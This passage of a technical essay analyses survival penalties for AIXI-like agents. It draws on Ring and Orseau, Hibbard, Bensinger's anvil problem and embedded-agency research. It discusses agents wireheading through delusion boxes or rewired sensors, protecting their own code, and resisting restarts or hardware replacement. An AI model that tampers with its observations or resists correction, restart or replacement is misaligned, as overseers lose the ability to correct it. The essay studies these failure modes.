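| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next input | Feeds itself a predictable stream | Guards its code, but the box blinds it to threats |
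| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out hypotheses about the world | Does not use it consistently | Guards its code, so as to go on learning |

The goal-seeking agent will use the box even if it gives the box a low probability. Its utility halves with every cycle of delay, so if honest work would take 10 cycles and a forged series of observations takes 3, any probability above 1/128 is enough. The knowledge-seeking agent is different because it learns nothing about the world behind the box from observations it wrote itself.

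Ring and Orseau moved the agent's code into the environment, where events could change it, and defined a "survival agent" for comparison. This agent gets a utility of 1 in each cycle in which its code is identical to the original and 0 in every other cycle. This is close to a pure survival penalty, because the agent has no other goal.

Ring and Orseau argued that the optimal reinforcement learner behaves exactly like the survival agent under two assumptions. First, the environment can replace the agent's code with only one alternative, a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. Second, the box can change the reward without hiding anything else, so the agent still sees danger coming. The optimal agent keeps the box at 1 while its code is intact, and the reward drops to 0 once the simpleton takes over. Apart from a one-cycle lag not addressed in their argument,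 this reward equals the survival agent's utility, which is 1 exactly when the code is intact. The two agents also look equally far ahead, so they choose the same actions. Ring and Orseau expected agents that still have to learn their environment to end up behaving the same way, but they did not prove it.

The argument depends heavily on how the simpleton behaves. If this replacement code left the box at 1, the rewards would continue, and the reinforcement learner would have no reason to resist the replacement. The model also leaves out hardware failure. An infinitely fast device outside the environment runs whatever code is stored in the environment, so an agent can lose its program but not its processor.

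Even so, the result counts against putting the hardware clause into the reward signal. The reinforcement learner already protects its code without a survival penalty, and adding one would change nothing, because the box would overwrite the penalty's zeros. The agent protects the box and the program that keeps the box set to 1, and it protects the named computer only if it believes they depend on that computer.

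### The percept history

A designer could instead write the clause into a utility function that the agent evaluates itself. Suppose every percept includes a reading from a health sensor on the computer, and $C$ is 0 for any history in which the sensor reads "failed". Nobody has to deliver this penalty, and the agent doesn't have to guess the rule. The penalty can also cancel both past and future utility.

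However, the agent now has reason to keep the reading at "working", which it can do by repairing the computer or by disconnecting the sensor and wiring in a permanent "working" signal. It chooses the option with the higher net value. In the pump example, the agent tampers because tampering subtracts only 1 unit. If it subtracted 3, tampering would net only 7, and the agent would replace the pump.

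A burnt-out computer may also produce no reading. If the sensor shares the computer's power supply, its last reading may well be "working", so a penalty triggered by a "failed" reading would never apply. The designer could count silence as failure, but then a battery-powered transmitter that repeats "working" would prevent the penalty.

Ring and Orseau's survival agent looks like an exception. Its utility depends on something it observes, the copy of its code that arrives with each observation, yet they thought it would generally avoid the box because the box provides no information about threats to its code. It would use the box in an environment that attacked agents for not using it. The agent gains nothing by faking its observations because, in their model, the box does not alter that copy of the code. A designer with a tamper-proof health sensor would have the same advantage.

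In the top-scoring comment on Bensinger's post, jimrandomh rejects this whole approach, arguing that a designer who limits the utility function to a sensory channel has "already lost". Such a function either is wrong, because it scores appearances, or contains a hidden second induction system. To tell a working computer from a convincing picture of one, the function would have to infer the state of the world from raw data, which is already the role of AIXI's hypotheses.

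### The world model

jimrandomh's alternative was to define utility on the agent's model of the world. Kaj_Sotala then pointed to an existing paper on the idea. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, computed utility in two steps. First, the agent infers a model from its history of actions and observations. The model is a single program $q_0$, the most probable one given the history and a preference for short programs, and it may include chance events and states of the world that the agent cannot see. Second, the agent scores the history by averaging over what those hidden states may have been:

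$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\; u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

Here $z$ is one possible sequence of hidden states, and $u_{q_0}(h,z)$ is the utility of the history if that sequence is the true one. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.7 that the named computer is still working. With the hardware clause, an ordinary utility of 10 then becomes 7, whatever the health sensor displays. Because the history includes actions, if the agent has rewired the sensor, the model can take that into account and stop treating "working" as evidence.

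Hibbard tested the idea on two toy worlds. The first has three on-off variables. The agent sees two of them and scores a point whenever its action matches the third. It can also use a delusion box, which overwrites its observations. One variable breaks its usual pattern in 1 per cent of cycles, so the agent needs fresh observations to keep track of the variable it can't see. Hibbard proved that this agent does not use the box. In the second world, an agent with unaltered observations averages 0.875 per cycle, and one that keeps using the box averages 0.5. Hibbard acknowledged that two examples do not prove the point for a broad class of agents.

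In both examples, the agent is rewarded for being right about the world, so accurate observations are valuable almost by definition. The hardware clause instead rewards a state of the world, and the agent needs accurate readings only to make repairs in time. But tampering with the readings still gains it nothing, because the burnt-out computer remains in its model.

This protection depends on which state of the world the designer chooses. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on an inner state of the world that its self-delusion does not affect. Wireheading means seizing control of one's own reward. The paper adds that some utility functions over states directly endorse self-delusion. A clause that protected the green light on the health monitor would do so, because the light is part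 of the world, just as the computer is.

Another commenter, Adele_L, pointed to a variant by Alex Mennen that stays closer to AIXI. AIXI's formula multiplies the sum of rewards by the total weight of the programs that fit. Moving the rewards inside the sum over programs changes nothing, because all the programs in that sum print the same rewards. But once the rewards are there, a function that can examine the program itself can take their place, and Mennen made that replacement:

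$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \;\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} u(q, a_{1:m})\; 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Apart from $u$, the symbols are the same as in AIXI's formula, where $q(a_{1:m})$ is the output of program $q$. A program and a sequence of actions determine every event in a hypothetical world, including those the agent never observes. Suppose two programs both print "working" in every cycle, but in one the computer is running and in the other it has burnt out and a doctored sensor hides the failure. A function of percepts must give both worlds the same utility, whereas Mennen's $u$ can give the first 10 and the second 0.

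Mennen's agent also keeps all its hypotheses, while Hibbard's commits to the most probable one. If the program in which the computer is running has a probability of 0.8 and the one in which it has burnt out has 0.2, Mennen's agent takes the second program into account, but Hibbard's ignores it unless its chosen program itself includes a chance of failure. This makes Mennen's version better suited to a penalty meant to cover unlikely disasters.

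Either version can make an agent protect a machine that it expects to outlive. *AIXI and Existential Despair* describes a world model in which the agent's machine obeys physical law, but the agent's outputs enter the world from outside along a wire. An agent with this model may expect to keep producing outputs after the machine is destroyed. The hardware clause would still give it a reason to protect the machine, because the model includes the machine's destruction, which makes utility zero.

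In the discussion under Bensinger's post, a commenter called dankane imagined AIXI discovering a large computer, BRAIN, whose outputs always match AIXI's own. Bensinger replied that AIXI would treat BRAIN as one more tool, and that an agent experiments much more carefully on an object it thinks is itself than on a useful toy. Here too, attaching the penalty to BRAIN would give the agent a reason to be similarly careful with it, even if it still saw BRAIN as a tool.

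### Finding the computer in a program

All this assumes that the utility function can locate the computer. Houshalter objected that predicting a sensory channel is straightforward, but that it is unclear how to even begin writing a program that models the universe and finds a copy of itself in the model. One would also need a function that assigns a sensible utility to the state of any Turing machine.

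This is a serious problem for Mennen's formula because the function $u$ has to evaluate every program that fits the history, and these programs have no common way of representing the world. One may track atoms, another rooms and furniture, and a third may produce the right percepts by a shortcut that doesn't represent any computers. Mennen showed where a utility function over worlds would go in AIXI, but left open how to write one.

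The hardware clause avoids part of the objection because it refers to a computer. For agents that need to locate themselves, V_V suggested giving AIXItl, a computable approximation of AIXI, its own source code so that it could recognise copies of itself inside its hypotheses. Squark claimed to have a formalism that already defined utility on the world. matheist was still not convinced that anyone could build such a thing, since an agent has direct access only to its perceptions.

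Hibbard's paper gives the most practical answer, which is to stop trying to handle arbitrary worlds. The designer supplies a specification, such as a text description, a photograph or a recording, and an algorithm matches it to a structure in the agent's learned model. His example is a utility function that is 1 when "John Smith" is healthy and 0 otherwise, so the agent has to recognise both the man and his health. The paper assumes the matching algorithm and does not provide one. Hibbard concedes that a specification may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps looking. This seems a fair answer for an engineer who knows roughly what the world contains, but it doesn't answer Houshalter about AIXI, because AIXI's hypotheses include every program that fits its observations.

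The designer also has to decide what $C$ should be when a hypothesis contains no recognisable computer. If $C$ is 1, the agent has no reason to protect its computer until it has learned what computers are. If $C$ is 0, then in Mennen's version these hypotheses have no effect on the agent's choices, just like hypotheses in which failure is certain.

An agent that confidently mistakes the cabinet next door for the named computer will guard the wrong cabinet. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, observed that his approach needs an accurate model, and gave the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

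### Which computer?

Even with a perfect match, the agent can outlast the named computer. Suppose engineers offer to move the agent's program to new hardware that would triple its ordinary utility, and then to scrap the old computer. The agent would keep running, and faster, but the clause would multiply its utility by zero, so it has reason to refuse. If the engineers leave the old computer running, it has reason to accept.

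Agents may well want such upgrades. *Self modeling and motivated value selection* describes an agent whose average score rises every time it upgrades its hardware. Even a model far too small to simulate the world could learn this pattern and predict the next rise. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a self-modelling framework partly so that agents could evaluate increases in their own resources. Under the hardware clause, such an agent would buy new machines and maintain the obsolete one, so here the clause protects only the named object.

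itaibn0 similarly described an AIXI that runs on several machines in different places and pools their data. Whenever one machine is destroyed, the agent finds that it can no longer see or act in that place, and itaibn0 argued that it could learn from this to treat the loss of all its machines sensibly. Another commenter, lmm, asked how the agent would get from a blank input to the conclusion that its goals were in danger. itaibn0 replied that if losing machines did not set back its goals, even an agent with a sound picture of itself should not mind losing them.

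The hardware clause disrupts this reasoning. If the agent runs on five machines, each with an independent 10 per cent risk of failure, the chance that at least one survives is 99.999 per cent. But if the clause names one machine, the agent counts only that machine's 90 per cent chance. It would sacrifice the other four machines to save the named one, and if the named machine failed first, the agent would survive on the others with a utility of zero. A clause that required at least one working machine would come much closer to protecting the agent.

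Whether gradual repair triggers the penalty depends on the specification. Suppose technicians replace a fan, then the memory, then the processor, until no original part remains. If the specification refers to the serial number on the case, the agent has to protect the case, but everything inside can change. If it refers to the original material, a worn-out processor leaves the agent with no good option, since replacing it and neglecting it both trigger the penalty. If it refers to whatever machine does a certain job in a certain room, repairs trigger no penalty, and the clause protects the agent for as long as the agent's program is part of that job. Hibbard noted that the match between specification and model may change as an agent learns, so the agent could switch from protecting one object to protecting another without anyone editing the clause.

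If "cease to function" is read literally, it includes switching the computer off and on again, even for ten seconds. The agent would then resist a restart as strongly as destruction, although the restart would not harm it. If a restart happened anyway, the multiplier would already be zero, so every future would be worth the same and the agent would have no remaining reason to protect the computer or do anything else.

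Ring and Orseau's survival agent, which scores each cycle separately, has a milder version of this problem. In one of their environments, a certain action causes the agent's code to disappear for one cycle and return in the next. They argued that once the agent assigns this environment a high enough probability, it never takes that action again, and so never learns whether the action has become harmless. A designer could make the hardware clause count only permanent failures, so that the agent would accept a restart if it expected someone to switch the computer back on. The clause would then need a time limit, because a computer that is off could always be switched back on later.

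Whether an interruption triggers the survival penalty depends on what the penalty is computed from. A comment in *Failures of an embodied AIXI* describes a version of AIXItl that writes a program for a robot, lets it run to the end and is then restored from a backup. This agent measures time in cycles of input and output, so it does not experience the gap between two cycles, however long it is. A penalty computed from the agent's percept history would not apply unless a later percept revealed the gap, while one computed from its world model could set utility to zero because of the gap.

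Finally, the agent might put the named computer in a vault with its own power supply and leave it running an empty loop. The computer is functioning, so $C$ is 1. If the agent can work from other machines, this may be its best plan, since it makes the named computer very safe and sacrifices almost no ordinary utility. If it cannot move, idling the computer sacrifices a lot of ordinary utility, and under the multiplier, a plan that halves ordinary utility is worthwhile only if it more than doubles the computer's chance of survival. Here the clause protects only the named computer, so a technician could erase the last trace of the agent from it and install unrelated software, and $C$ would still be 1.

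## Whether the agent can foresee its own failure

A survival penalty influences an agent only if the agent predicts the event that triggers the penalty. In the pump example, the agent correctly put the chance of a burnt-out computer at 50 per cent, so the world-model clause made it replace the pump. If it had put the chance at 10 per cent, carrying on would have been worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, against 7.92 for a new pump, so it would have taken no precautions. With these values, the clause makes the agent replace the pump only if it puts the risk above about 21 per cent. Critics of AIXI think AIXI would put the chance of its own destruction close to zero, whatever it had learned about computers and anvils.

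### The case that AIXI cannot expect an end

Bensinger's dialogue, in which AIXI's defender, Xia, proposes one patch after another, rests on an argument with four steps:

1. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that print percepts and leave out the process that chooses the actions.
2. A program that can stop needs a rule that a program which simply carries on can do without. It is therefore longer, and the simplicity prior gives it less weight.
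3. AIXI has only ever seen percepts followed by more percepts, so it has no evidence that could make up the difference.
4. AIXI will therefore never strongly expect its percepts to end, even with an anvil in mid-air above its computer.

Xia objects that a good predictor who sees 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 will expect 2 and then zeros forever, which is a kind of ending. Bensinger replies that no real agent about to jump off a cliff would have such a tidy history. AIXI's past mixes rewards and punishments, and every run of zeros in it eventually ended, so the simplest program that fits that past is very unlikely to predict unending zeros after the jump. He compares AIXI to someone whose toaster has burned and cut them all morning in implausible ways. That person has good reason to expect another burn, but almost no reason to expect that making toast will end the universe.

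The argument implies that AIXI will consider death improbable but not impossible, so the argument's strength depends on how improbable death is. Suppose only two programs fit AIXI's history, one in which percepts continue after the anvil lands and one in which they stop. AIXI expects 1,000 units of future reward if it leaves the anvil alone and an extra 0.01 if it drops the anvil and survives. If the second program is 16 bits longer, AIXI puts the chance of death at about 1 in 65,000. The expected loss is then 0.015, which exceeds the 0.01 gain, so AIXI leaves the anvil alone. With one more bit, the expected loss falls to 0.008, and AIXI drops the anvil.

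### Whether an ending needs extra code

Cyan, a statistician who commented on the post, doubted that programs predicting a strange afterlife are shorter. Cyan argued that by the time AIXI has learned how the world works, its best programs describe ordinary physics. To predict something other than ordinary breakage when the anvil lands, a program needs an exception for the piece of matter that runs AIXI, and the exception makes the program longer. itaibn0 answered that every program to which AIXI gives significant weight already treats that piece of matter as special, because AIXI's percepts come from there. Cyan replied that AIXI can learn where its percepts come from, and that this is consistent with physics, whereas an exemption from physics is false.

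Cole Wyeth, who has since worked with Hutter on AIXI, made a related point in a much later comment on Bensinger's post. A program's output can end without a halt instruction, because the program can loop forever without printing anything more. Standard AIXI therefore already includes histories that end among its hypotheses. Wyeth accepted that the probability of an ending eventually approaches zero, but saw no reason why an ending could not be the most plausible hypothesis in some cases.

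A program might simulate the laboratory and print a percept whenever the simulated camera sends a frame. Once the anvil crushes the camera, the simulation continues but no more frames arrive, so the program prints nothing. A program that kept printing pictures would be longer, since it would need a rule for producing them without a camera. This seems to answer the second step of Bensinger's argument well wherever AIXI's leading programs simulate a physical room. The step is easier to defend for programs that predict percepts from surface patterns and contain no camera.

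An anonymous AIXI researcher, one of three whose comments Bensinger passed on, thought the question of endings mattered little. AIXI can consider a future in which it sees only black and receives a fixed reward, and the researcher saw no real distinction between that and having no percepts at all. For a reward maximiser, this is right if the fixed reward is zero, because death is equivalent to a state of zero reward. But this equivalence does not establish how much probability AIXI assigns to the black screen.

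The camera example also covers only part of the machine. Suppose the anvil crushes the processor but leaves the camera and the robot arm intact. Every program receives AIXI's actions from outside, so a program that simulates the machine keeps sending actions to the simulated arm and collecting frames from the simulated camera even after the simulated processor is destroyed. Bensinger's worry is therefore much stronger for the processor than for the rest of the machine.

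V_V proposed hypotheses that also cover the processor. Some programs accept one more action from AIXI, then ignore later ones and pass control to a subroutine, AGENT, inside the simulated world. If the last accepted action drops an anvil on AGENT, nothing is left in the simulation to earn rewards, and AIXI can predict this. No program can run AIXI itself, so V_V took AGENT to be a weighted mixture of computable approximations.

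Bensinger had conceded that AIXI's hypotheses include such reasoners, but objected that AIXI would not give them a reasonable prior probability and that none of them identifies AIXI as "me". The first objection is a real difficulty, because a program of V_V's kind must specify the cycle in which control passes, and AIXI needs a different program for each cycle. Specifying cycle 1,000,000 takes about 20 bits, which divides the program's weight by roughly a million. V_V himself asked how AIXI could learn to favour such programs in a world where one mistake may be fatal, and suggested built-in knowledge and tutoring, which humans seem to rely on.

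Xia's other patches edit the hypotheses directly. Programmers could delete every program in which good rewards continue after signs of imminent death, but they would have to list every image a webcam might show just before death. They could add a special DEATH symbol and delete programs that print anything else after it, but a program that never prints the symbol would still be simpler. Or they could start AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if its body breaks. Bensinger thought that this false belief would either spread and make AIXI avoid harmless things, or fail to spread and disappear once AIXI tested it.

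### What damage short of death can teach

In a comment on Bensinger's post, Wyeth reports that Hutter, with whom he discussed the anvil problem, thinks it will not matter in practice. Just as a person writing on paper can see the pen, the hand and the words, AIXI can watch its own actions through its camera and build a model of its hardware from what it sees. Wyeth's summary makes an exception for the part that produces and stores the actions, which the model may leave out. That part is the processor, so Hutter's answer is convincing if the anvil falls on the arm but incomplete if it falls on the computer.

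itaibn0's AIXI, which runs on several machines in different places, can gather evidence about processors as well, because each machine it loses takes a processor with it and the agent survives elsewhere to learn from the loss. But if someone cut the cables between the machines, the agent would split into several, and itaibn0 did not think it clear how any of them would learn to behave sensibly.

An agent might learn to foresee its own destruction by watching other agents be destroyed. matheist imagined several copies of AIXItl, a computable approximation of AIXI, in one room with mirrors. The commenter cromulented objected that the destruction of copy B is just one more percept for copy A, whose own input continues. matheist then gave each copy a socket through which it could read the others' observations and rewards. When an anvil falls on one machine, the others read garbage from it. If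 the simplest explanation of all these streams treats the machines alike, each survivor should expect garbage in its own stream if an anvil falls on it. cromulented also objected that a full model of AIXItl is too large to be one of AIXItl's own hypotheses. That objection still stands, but the copies need only a rough rule about what anvils do to such machines.

dankane's BRAIN, the large computer whose outputs always match AIXI's, is a direct test of the processor. AIXI could make a trivial change to BRAIN so that at some unimportant moment its output differs from AIXI's own, and see which of the two the world obeys. If the world obeys BRAIN, AIXI learns that its outputs reach the world only through this machine. To Bensinger's reply that BRAIN would still be only a tool, dankane answered that AIXI need not foresee the end of its percepts, because losing all influence over its percepts and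 rewards is reason enough to be careful. Tyrrell_McAllister likewise asked why AIXI's hope of a better place would not give way to a fear of becoming a spirit cut off from the only world it cares about. Bensinger's dialogue allows for influence by some other route, such as telepathy, but an agent that has watched BRAIN control everything has little evidence for one.

However, dankane's test assumes that AIXI can tell the action it chose from the action BRAIN put out. AIXI's usual definition doesn't make this distinction. It covers histories in which AIXI made every choice, and the usual extension to other histories takes the recorded actions as given. If engineers interfere with the chip and the arm jerks to the left, AIXI proceeds as though someone had chosen to move left, and learns nothing about the chip. The anonymous researcher quoted above was less concerned, because if interference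 swaps the effects of two actions in a computable way, the result is another computable environment, which AIXI can learn like any other.

Fox's *Anvil Problem* mentions an argument that a careful redefinition of AIXI's off-policy behaviour may solve the problem in practice. Off-policy behaviour is what an agent does after actions it would not have chosen. Wyeth's version makes AIXI ignore its record of past actions and recalculate what it would have done in each earlier cycle. AIXI can then compare the calculated actions with what its camera shows its body doing. The two normally match but differ when engineers touch the chip, so AIXI can learn that physical events in the chip corrupt its actions. Wyeth proved that such an agent, when its actions are corrupted, does exactly as well as an uncorrupted AIXI whose environment contains the corruption. The agent could infer from harmless experiments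 on its chip that an anvil would corrupt all its later actions. The proof covers the ideal agent, and the argument about the anvil also assumes that engineers run the harmless experiments before AIXI has access to anything heavy.

### Training by near misses

Xia's main alternative is to leave AIXI's beliefs alone and train its behaviour with small punishments for near misses. This extends Hutter's suggestion that a human could teach AIXI with a reward button. In a controlled laboratory, trainers could also expose AIXI to barely safe changes, such as a magnet on a fuse that slows its right arm. Xia expects the lessons to generalise, so that AIXI would recognise a ninth deadly thing after learning that eight others hurt more as they come closer.

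Bensinger accepted that AIXI generalises extremely well, but argued that it would generalise about what its trainers consider deadly rather than what is actually deadly. A further problem is that trainers can keep a laboratory robot away from cliffs, but a search-and-rescue robot has to work on them, where one wrong movement destroys it before trainers can punish it.

Small, brief punishments also leave AIXI with a reason to jump if it suspects there is a large reward at the bottom of the cliff. Bensinger suggested that, to prevent this, the expected punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still earn before its horizon. With 1,000 cycles left and at most 1 unit of reward in each, that is 1,000 units. If AIXI thinks there is only a 50% chance that anyone will press the button, the punishment itself would have to be 2,000 units.

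Trainers can hardly demonstrate a punishment of that size near every cliff, so Xia proposes a series of punishments that rises towards a large but finite limit. If the punishment starts at 1 and doubles with each step towards the edge, AIXI can predict a punishment of 1,024 at the eleventh step without taking that step. Bensinger objected that avoiding the huge punishment might dominate everything AIXI does, and that the scheme relies on humans tricking an excellent predictor into expecting a punishment that nobody would deliver.

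AIXI may well work out that the punishments come from a trainer and not from the danger itself. If it then moves slightly closer to the edge while the trainer is away and nothing happens, the increasing punishments it received earlier will no longer deter it.

Commenters pointed out that children learn in much the same way. Cyan wrote that without precautions and constant watching, Cyan's children would long ago have maimed or killed themselves through such mistakes. Peterdjones added that pain, though imperfect, keeps most people from suicidal stupidity, and that an AIXI that destroys itself only wastes money. Bensinger replied by distinguishing mistakes caused by too little data from those caused by a biased prior. Children outgrow the first kind, he argued, but AIXI would carry its bias into every new situation. The distinction is fair, but it helps his case only if AIXI's prior is biased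 against endings, which Cyan and Wyeth disputed.

### Survival as evidence of safety

Martin and colleagues used semimeasure loss as AIXI's estimate of its chance of death and proved how the estimate changes while AIXI stays alive. They call an environment safe if it has no chance of death after any history, and risky otherwise. Every risky environment has a safe twin, made by rescaling the probabilities of the next percept to add up to 1. If the risky environment gives two percepts probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, leaving a 0.1 chance of death, its twin gives them 2/3 and 1/3.

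In a safe, computable environment, AIXI's estimate tends to zero with probability 1, whatever actions it takes (Theorem 9). This is what one would hope. Theorem 10 concerns an AIXI that is really in a risky environment, and compares its belief in that environment with its belief in the safe twin. The ratio never rises, and in each cycle that AIXI survives, it changes by a simple factor:

$$\frac{w_{\text{risky}}}{w_{\text{safe}}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{w_{\text{risky}}}{w_{\text{safe}}} \times (1 - L)$$

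Here the $w$'s are AIXI's current degrees of belief and $L$ is the true chance of death in that cycle. Suppose $L$ is 10 per cent in every cycle and AIXI starts with equal belief in the two environments. After 44 cycles the ratio is $0.9^{44}$, or slightly less than 0.01. If these are its only hypotheses, AIXI now estimates its chance of dying in the next cycle at about 0.1 per cent, a hundredth of the true figure.

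Only its own death could give AIXI evidence that it is in the risky environment, and it cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect, meaning that the evidence is skewed because an agent has to be alive to collect it. AIXI's reasoning is reasonable, because if safe and risky environments were equally common, 99 per cent of the agents that survived 44 cycles would be in safe ones. But the agents that survive in the risky environment draw the same conclusion, and they grow more confident in it as they survive more danger.

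Theorem 11 extends this to the limit by showing that, if the true environment is computable and risky, AIXI's estimated chance of death on the path it actually takes still tends to zero. The proof takes the squared gaps between AIXI's predictions and those of the safe twin, and shows that their expected sum over all cycles is at most 0.69 times the length in bits of the twin's shortest description. For a twin that takes 100 bits to describe, the limit is 69. The theorem requires AIXI's simplicity prior, whereas Theorems 9 and 10 also hold for other mixtures. It is also of little use for an environment with a constant 10 per cent risk, because no agent survives there for ever. The steady decline in Theorem 10 is the informative result for that case.

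AIXI can become sure that it will survive on its present course and still believe that another action would kill it. Martin and colleagues give the example of an environment with two actions, one always safe and the other a jump off a cliff that is always fatal. An AIXI that never jumps sees only safe actions and the percepts that follow them. An environment where the jump is fatal and one where it is harmless predict this history equally well, so their relative weights don't change. Only an AIXI that takes risks and survives them becomes convinced that it cannot die.

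The cliff example assumes that AIXI refuses the first jump, which requires it to already give the fatal environment enough weight. Bensinger doubts that it would, so the example does not answer him. The theorems also count against part of Xia's training plan. If the barely safe experiments carry a real risk of death, each one AIXI survives makes it more confident that it is safe, and the trainer's punishments would have to outweigh that effect.

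### Formal models of embedded agents

An embedded agent treats itself as part of the world it is trying to predict. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to prove the failures that critics commonly attribute to AIXI. They studied the most direct repair, which researchers usually assumed, without proof, would fail. This repair, joint AIXI, drops the special status of actions and predicts actions and percepts as a single sequence. One program can then explain both what the camera shows and what the agent does, so in principle damage to the processor could show up as a change in the actions.

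No program in the mixture generates the agent's real actions, because the agent is uncomputable. Wyeth and Hutter therefore asked what happens if an adversary chooses them. They used a very simple environment, in which each percept repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's predictor assigns to the whole sequence of correct percepts shrinks to zero, while ordinary AIXI's predictor keeps that probability above a fixed level. But joint AIXI might never produce such actions itself, so Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether it would behave well in reasonable environments.

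They also proved that if the predictor's probabilities are always rescaled to add up to 1, it eventually learns any deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, even when an adversary picks the actions. But rescaling removes the semimeasure loss, which Martin and colleagues interpret as the probability of death, so on their reading the rescaled predictor gives death a probability of exactly zero. It could still predict a black screen and no reward, but not that its percepts would stop.

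*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adds a more basic objection, that the combined behaviour of joint AIXI and its environment may fall outside the agent's own hypotheses. Even if a program can approximate the environment from below, there may be no program that can approximate the combined behaviour in this way.

Wyeth and Hutter are more hopeful about reflective AIXI, developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its larger set of hypotheses includes machines that can consult a "reflective" oracle. The agent is then no harder to compute than the worlds it considers, so its own actions need not look like an adversary's. A program can also approximate reflective AIXI, with answers that improve over time. But reflective AIXI itself still has unlimited computing power, which no real machine has.

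Self-AIXI, another variant, is uncertain about both its own policy and its environment, but its prior treats the two as independent. Nothing it learns about the computer it runs on can therefore change its beliefs about its policy, and it would need that connection to foresee how an anvil dropped on the computer would affect its actions. Orseau and Ring went further and proposed an agent that is only a collection of bits inside the environment's computation. Wyeth and Hutter think this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but makes so few assumptions that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence.

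### What the hardware clause asks the agent to predict

The hardware clause requires the agent to predict that a particular machine will break, which is much easier than the predictions these models are meant to make. AIXI can observe machines breaking without losing any percepts, so programs that describe such breakage need no rule about percepts ending.

With a world-model utility that is never negative, the agent doesn't even have to decide whether its percepts would end. The table returns to the anvil that promises an extra 0.01 on top of 1,000 and shows the future utility of dropping it under different hypotheses:

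| What happens when the anvil lands | Ordinary AIXI | With the hardware clause |
|---|---|---|
| The computer breaks and percepts stop | 0 | 0 |
| The computer breaks and percepts continue | 1,000.01 | 0 |
| The computer survives | 1,000.01 | 1,000.01 |

Bensinger and his commenters disagreed about how AIXI would divide its belief between the first two rows. With the clause, both rows are worth 0, so the division doesn't affect the choice. If the agent thinks the computer has even a 1 per cent chance of breaking, dropping the anvil is worth about 990, compared with 1,000 for leaving it alone. christopherj's claim about behaviour is therefore sound for the anvil, if the designer can specify the machine and attach the clause to the world model. A clause attached to rewards or sensor readings works only if the agent predicts what it will receive after the computer breaks, so the disagreement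 about AIXI's beliefs would matter again.

The selection effect in Theorem 10 still partly applies to the clause. If the agent runs on the named computer, it has only ever seen that computer working, and each dangerous cycle it survives supports the hypothesis that this machine never fails. But it can also watch similar machines fail. To keep believing that its own computer is safe, it then needs a hypothesis that exempts one machine from a general rule, and the exemption takes extra bits to describe. Suppose it takes 20 bits and the true risk is 10 per cent per cycle. The odds in favour of the exemption start at about one to a million and grow by a factor of 1/0.9 with each cycle survived, so they become even after 132 cycles. Only about one agent in a million lasts that long. A designer could therefore make the clause much more effective by letting the agent see early on that other computers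 break.

An agent can still make the Cartesian mistake of expecting to go on acting after its processor stops. This matters if a designer wants the agent to tolerate restarts and so makes the clause count only permanent failures. The agent may then plan to break the computer for some gain and repair it afterwards with its robot arm. It correctly predicts that the computer will break, but not that the arm will stop working as a result. Under the literal clause, which counts any stoppage, the same agent would not break the computer.

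## Protected memory and self-modification

The hardware clause imposes no penalty if a technician erases the agent and leaves the named computer running. The memory clause covers this case, but christopherj did not specify which bits to protect, what counts as overwriting them, or what the sanity check should accept.

### Which bits and which changes

Protected bits can change through damage, learning or a deliberate upgrade. Damage is the difficult case if the penalty is applied literally, because a bit flipped by a cosmic ray has changed without passing any check, so utility drops to zero even if the flip is harmless. Over a long enough run, some flip is almost certain, and every plan then has the same utility of zero, as it does under a hardware clause with no deadline.

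A designer can avoid this by having the clause protect the information the bits encode. Suppose the machine stores three copies of each item and reads them by majority vote, and each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of corruption between repairs. There is about a 3 per cent chance that at least one copy changes, but only about a 0.03 per cent chance that the majority reading does. A clause that counts every physical change gives the agent a reason to refuse backups, because each extra copy adds to the risk, whereas a clause that counts changes in the majority reading gives it a reason to make more backups.

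Protecting memory can also conflict with learning. AIXI avoids this conflict because it adds each new percept to the end of its record and never changes earlier bits, but machines with limited memory have to overwrite old data. Q-learning, for example, is a standard method that keeps a table of how good each action seems in each situation and revises an entry after every step. If the clause protected that table by checking that it stayed the same, the agent would lose all its utility the first time it changed an entry.

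*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines a policy as a map from whole histories to actions, which can be used to distinguish ordinary learning from self-modification. Under this definition, a Q-learning agent follows a single policy even though its table keeps changing. A sensible memory clause would protect the rule that updates the table and allow any entry that the rule produced from a real percept. An upgrade replaces the rule itself, and whether the clause should apply depends on how good the new rule is.

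The right check also depends on what the bits are for. A speed test might be a reasonable check for new code, but it would be useless for stored experience, which should normally change only when new experience is added. The utility function should not change unless its designers want to correct it. Because it also contains the memory clause, replacing it removes the penalty for doing so.

### Agents that can rewrite their own code

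*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) studies agents modelled on AIXI that can modify their own code. The environment can read the code but not write to it, so only the agent can damage it. Such an agent is mortal in the sense that it can install code that no longer pursues its utility function. The paper introduces the "Simpleton Gambit" to test whether reward-, goal-, prediction- and knowledge-seeking agents would do this.

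LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* entry describes an offer in which the agent can have a larger reward than it could get in any other way, but only if it first modifies itself so that it can never again do anything except some default action. An environment needs only read-only access to the agent's code to make this offer, because it can inspect the code and give the reward only if the agent has made the change. A utility maximiser accepts a genuine offer because no other option gives as much reward. If it accepts a false one, it ends up with a very low reward and no way to recover.

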